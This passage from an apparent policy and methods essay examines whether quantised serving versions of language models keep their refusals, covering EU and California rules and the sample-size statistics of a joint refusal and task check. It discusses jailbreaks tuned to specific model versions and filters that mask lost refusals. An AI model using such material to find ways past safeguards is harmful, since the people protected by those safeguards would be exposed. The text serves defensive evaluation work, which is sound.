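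One could argue that a copy that has lost most of its refusals poses significantly more systemic risk, however little compute it took to make. The guidelines leave room for this argument by calling the threshold only "indicative", but a host would have little reason to expect it. The Commission explains the threshold partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This suggests that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, and quantisation is among the most foreseeable changes people make to a downloadable model. A developer could therefore test the common 4-bit formats before releasing the weights.

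Most models in the refusal experiments are too small to fall under the systemic-risk rules. The Commission estimates that training a model with one billion parameters typically takes about 10^23 operations, so one with 8 billion would usually be well below the rules' threshold of 10^25.

### California's "substantially modified" models

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Large developers, which the National Law Review describes as having annual revenues above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

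Quantisation changes nearly every weight in a model, but an 8-bit copy usually behaves almost exactly like the original, so whether the copy is "substantially modified" depends on what one measures. The section sets no threshold, but it requires each large developer to publish a framework describing how it decides when a model has changed enough. A developer could list a move to 4 bits as a substantial change or could count only new training, and its framework should make clear which.

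Even when the duty applies, the report doesn't have to show that ordinary refusals or task performance have been preserved. The law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Developers must list the languages a model supports, for example, but the section doesn't require test results for each one. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban could matter if a developer kept citing refusal results from a 16-bit model after learning that its 4-bit version did worse.

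So neither law requires a company to show that a serving change preserved both refusals and task performance. A company that wants to claim this has to design its own check.

### Designing a joint check

The check needs at least three sets of prompts, each with its own margin:

| Prompts | What would count against the changed model |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, including jailbreaks that the baseline sometimes answers | It refuses fewer of them |
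| Harmless requests that look harmful | It refuses more of them |
| Long tasks, such as mathematics, programming and tool use | It completes fewer of them correctly |

All three are necessary. The 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B that von Rad and colleagues tested would pass the test of plain misuse requests but fail the one of mathematics. Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B would pass the jailbreak test, but it refuses more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which would count against it.

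The company should run the prompts on the exact version that users will get, with the same precision, chips, software, chat format, default settings, system prompt and request routing. If the service has a separate filter that blocks harmful replies, the company should test with the filter on and off. A strong filter could block every harmful reply from both versions, which would hide a large drop in the model's own refusals until someone got past the filter.

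The baseline is sometimes a 4-bit model rather than a 16-bit one. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* describes the model as having "native" 4-bit quantisation, so a host that converted it to another format would have to compare the converted copy with the 4-bit original.

The check also needs a null comparison, such as a second run of the baseline or an 8-bit copy like Kaya's. A low flip rate between two baseline runs doesn't prove that the baseline is a good reference, because a deterministic server with a wrong setting can produce the same outputs both times.

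### Both claims must pass

The company should approve the change only if the model passes every test. Clinical trials use the same rule for co-primary endpoints, outcomes that must all succeed before researchers conclude that a treatment works. The scores should not be averaged, because a model that refused everything could offset a low mathematics score with a perfect score on harmful requests.

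This rule keeps the risk of a wrong approval low. If each test has a 5 per cent error rate and a copy's refusals have really fallen by the full margin, the copy has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the refusal test, and therefore at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all the tests.

But good copies will fail more often. If a copy is as good as the baseline and each of two tests has 80 per cent power, it will pass both 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time. With three such tests, it will pass all of them 51 per cent of the time. To restore an 80 per cent chance overall, each of two tests needs about 89 per cent power, and each of three needs about 93 per cent. These figures assume that random errors are independent across tests, which is reasonable because the tests use different prompts.

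Retrying until a copy passes can also undermine the check. Suppose a company makes five GPTQ copies with different sample texts, and each is bad enough to have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes could be as high as 23 per cent. The company can choose the best of several copies, but it should then test that copy on new prompts.

### How many prompts the check needs

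If 10 per cent of harmful prompts switch between being refused and being answered when the serving setup changes, a non-inferiority test with 80 per cent power needs 100 harmful prompts for a margin of about 7.9 percentage points, 400 for about 3.9 points, and about 1,550 for 2 points.

The table gives the approximate number of items for each set of prompts, assuming 10 per cent churn and no true difference. The numbers in the last two columns give an 80 per cent chance of passing everything.

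| Margin | One test alone | Each of two tests | Each of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 | 340 | 390 |
| 3 points | 690 | 930 | 1,070 |
| 2 points | 1,550 | 2,100 | 2,420 |
| 1 point | 6,180 | 8,380 | 9,660 |

With 1,550 harmful prompts, about 155 labels would flip. The copy would pass with a 2-point margin if it lost 82 refusals and gained 73, but not if it lost 83 and gained 72. With 100 prompts and ten flips, the copy would pass with a 7.9-point margin if it lost six refusals and gained four. That result would show little, because a company can't rule out a 7-point loss in refusals by checking 100 prompts.

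Churn can exceed 10 per cent. In Kaya's jailbreak test, 67 of 400 labels (about 17 per cent) flipped for the 4-bit Llama. At that rate, a single test with a 2-point margin would need about 2,600 prompts. A company can estimate churn from a small pilot, and if it counts flips without looking at their direction, it won't be tempted to choose a sample size that favours the copy.

For a change that rarely alters any result, such as a new batch size, fewer prompts may be enough. If no refusals are lost in n prompts, the true rate of lost refusals is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so 150 prompts with no losses would rule out a rate above 2 per cent. But the prompts have to be hard enough to reveal a loss.

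Finding enough harmful prompts is a practical problem. Even AdvBench has only 520, so a company would have to combine several sets. Rewording the same requests is a poor substitute because results for different versions of a request tend to be correlated. If a company wrote five versions of each of 310 requests, and results for versions of the same request had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,550 prompts would give only as much information as 1,550 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 517, independent prompts.

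### Mistakes by the judging model

A judging model's mistakes can make a loss of refusals look smaller than it is. If the judge correctly identifies 90 per cent of harmful replies and 90 per cent of safe ones, the measured difference between two versions is 0.8 times the true one (0.9 + 0.9 − 1). A real loss of 2.5 points would look like 2. To rule out a real loss of 2 points, the company would need a margin of 1.6.

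Random mistakes also create false flips. In the worst case, the judge's errors on the two versions' replies are independent. It would then give different labels to 18 per cent of the pairs that should have the same label, and a true churn of 10 per cent would look like 24 per cent. Together with the smaller margin, this would raise the number of prompts needed from 1,550 to about 5,900. The real number should be lower, because a judge will often make the same mistake on two similar replies, and replies with identical text will usually get the same label.

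More prompts won't help if the judge treats the two versions differently. For example, some judges count a damaged copy's nonsense as harmful. If this raises the copy's measured rate of harmful replies by 3 points, the error will stay at about 3 points however many prompts the company uses. The judge therefore needs a separate label for incoherent replies, and a copy that produces many of them should fail the task test.

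The best remedy is for people to read every pair of replies whose label flipped, without knowing which version produced which reply. Most of the apparent flips under batching that Kadadekar reviewed were scoring errors. The reviewers should also read a random sample of pairs whose labels stayed the same, because the judge may have missed some real changes. If they find no real changes in 300 such pairs, the judge probably missed changes in less than 1 per cent of the pairs whose labels stayed the same.

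### What it would cost

A joint check of a small model requires only modest computation. If a company uses 2,420 prompts in each of the three sets and runs the baseline twice and the copy once, it will generate about 21,800 replies. If replies to harmful and harmless requests average 500 tokens and long tasks average 5,000, the total is about 44 million tokens. This would take about 13 hours at 931 tokens per second, the normal speed in Gond and colleagues' test of Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models need more hardware, and judging the replies takes extra time.

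The two sets of refusal prompts account for only a sixth of the tokens, so a company that already runs long task tests can add refusal tests with fairly little extra computation. But a company that tests only refusals would have to generate about six times as many tokens to add the long tasks, which may be why someone would want to skip them.

Human review could cost more than the computation. If 10 per cent of the refusal labels flip, reviewers will have 484 pairs to read. At two minutes each, this would take about 16 hours, and much of the work would be unpleasant.

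A company can also save money by giving the cheaper test more statistical power. With one set of harmful prompts and one set of long tasks, it could use about 2,710 prompts and 1,750 tasks instead of 2,100 of each. This would keep the overall chance of passing at 80 per cent and use about 12 per cent fewer tokens. It is worthwhile only if the company can find enough harmful prompts.

Running the full check after every small update would be excessive, but it is sensible after changes to the weights, the precision of the attention cache or the serving software. For changes to batching, the company could first compare the text of the replies before and after the change, and run the full check only if more of them differ than when the same setup is rerun. Running a smaller set of prompts on the live service every day would help catch accidental faults.

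### Rare but serious harmful answers

An average refusal rate is a poor standard for the most dangerous requests. Suppose a model gives useful help with a biological weapon in 0.1 per cent of attempts, and a quantised copy does so in 2.1 per cent. The rise is 2 percentage points, but the copy is 21 times as likely to help. If someone tried 100 times with random sampling, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be about 10 per cent with the original and 88 per cent with the copy.

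The average can also hide which refusals the model lost. A copy tested on 1,550 prompts could pass with a net loss of nine refusals, and all nine could involve weapons. Refusing one more request for an insult doesn't make up for answering a request about nerve gas, whereas on a mathematics benchmark a newly solved problem can reasonably make up for a newly failed one.

An alternative is to require no harmful answers to the most serious requests. This is a good rule for a model that refused them all before the change, but a small test with no harmful answers can't rule out a low rate of them. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts with no harmful answers, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Repeating the same 300 requests ten times would give 3,000 attempts, but the result would apply only to those requests.

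Fixed prompts can also make a changed model look safer than it is. People often tune jailbreaks to a particular model, and one tuned on the 16-bit version may fail on the 4-bit copy only because the model has changed slightly. An attacker could tune a new one on the copy. Samwald and colleagues require companies that sign the Code to test their safeguards "under adversarial pressure", and after a large change in precision, these tests should include new attempts to jailbreak the served version.

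The joint check should therefore have two standards for refusals. Net differences and margins suit the broad range of harmful requests, where some flips are normal and most individual replies would do little damage. For a short list of the most serious requests, the company should sample many replies, have an expert read every harmful one, and hold back the change if the copy gives real help that the baseline did not.
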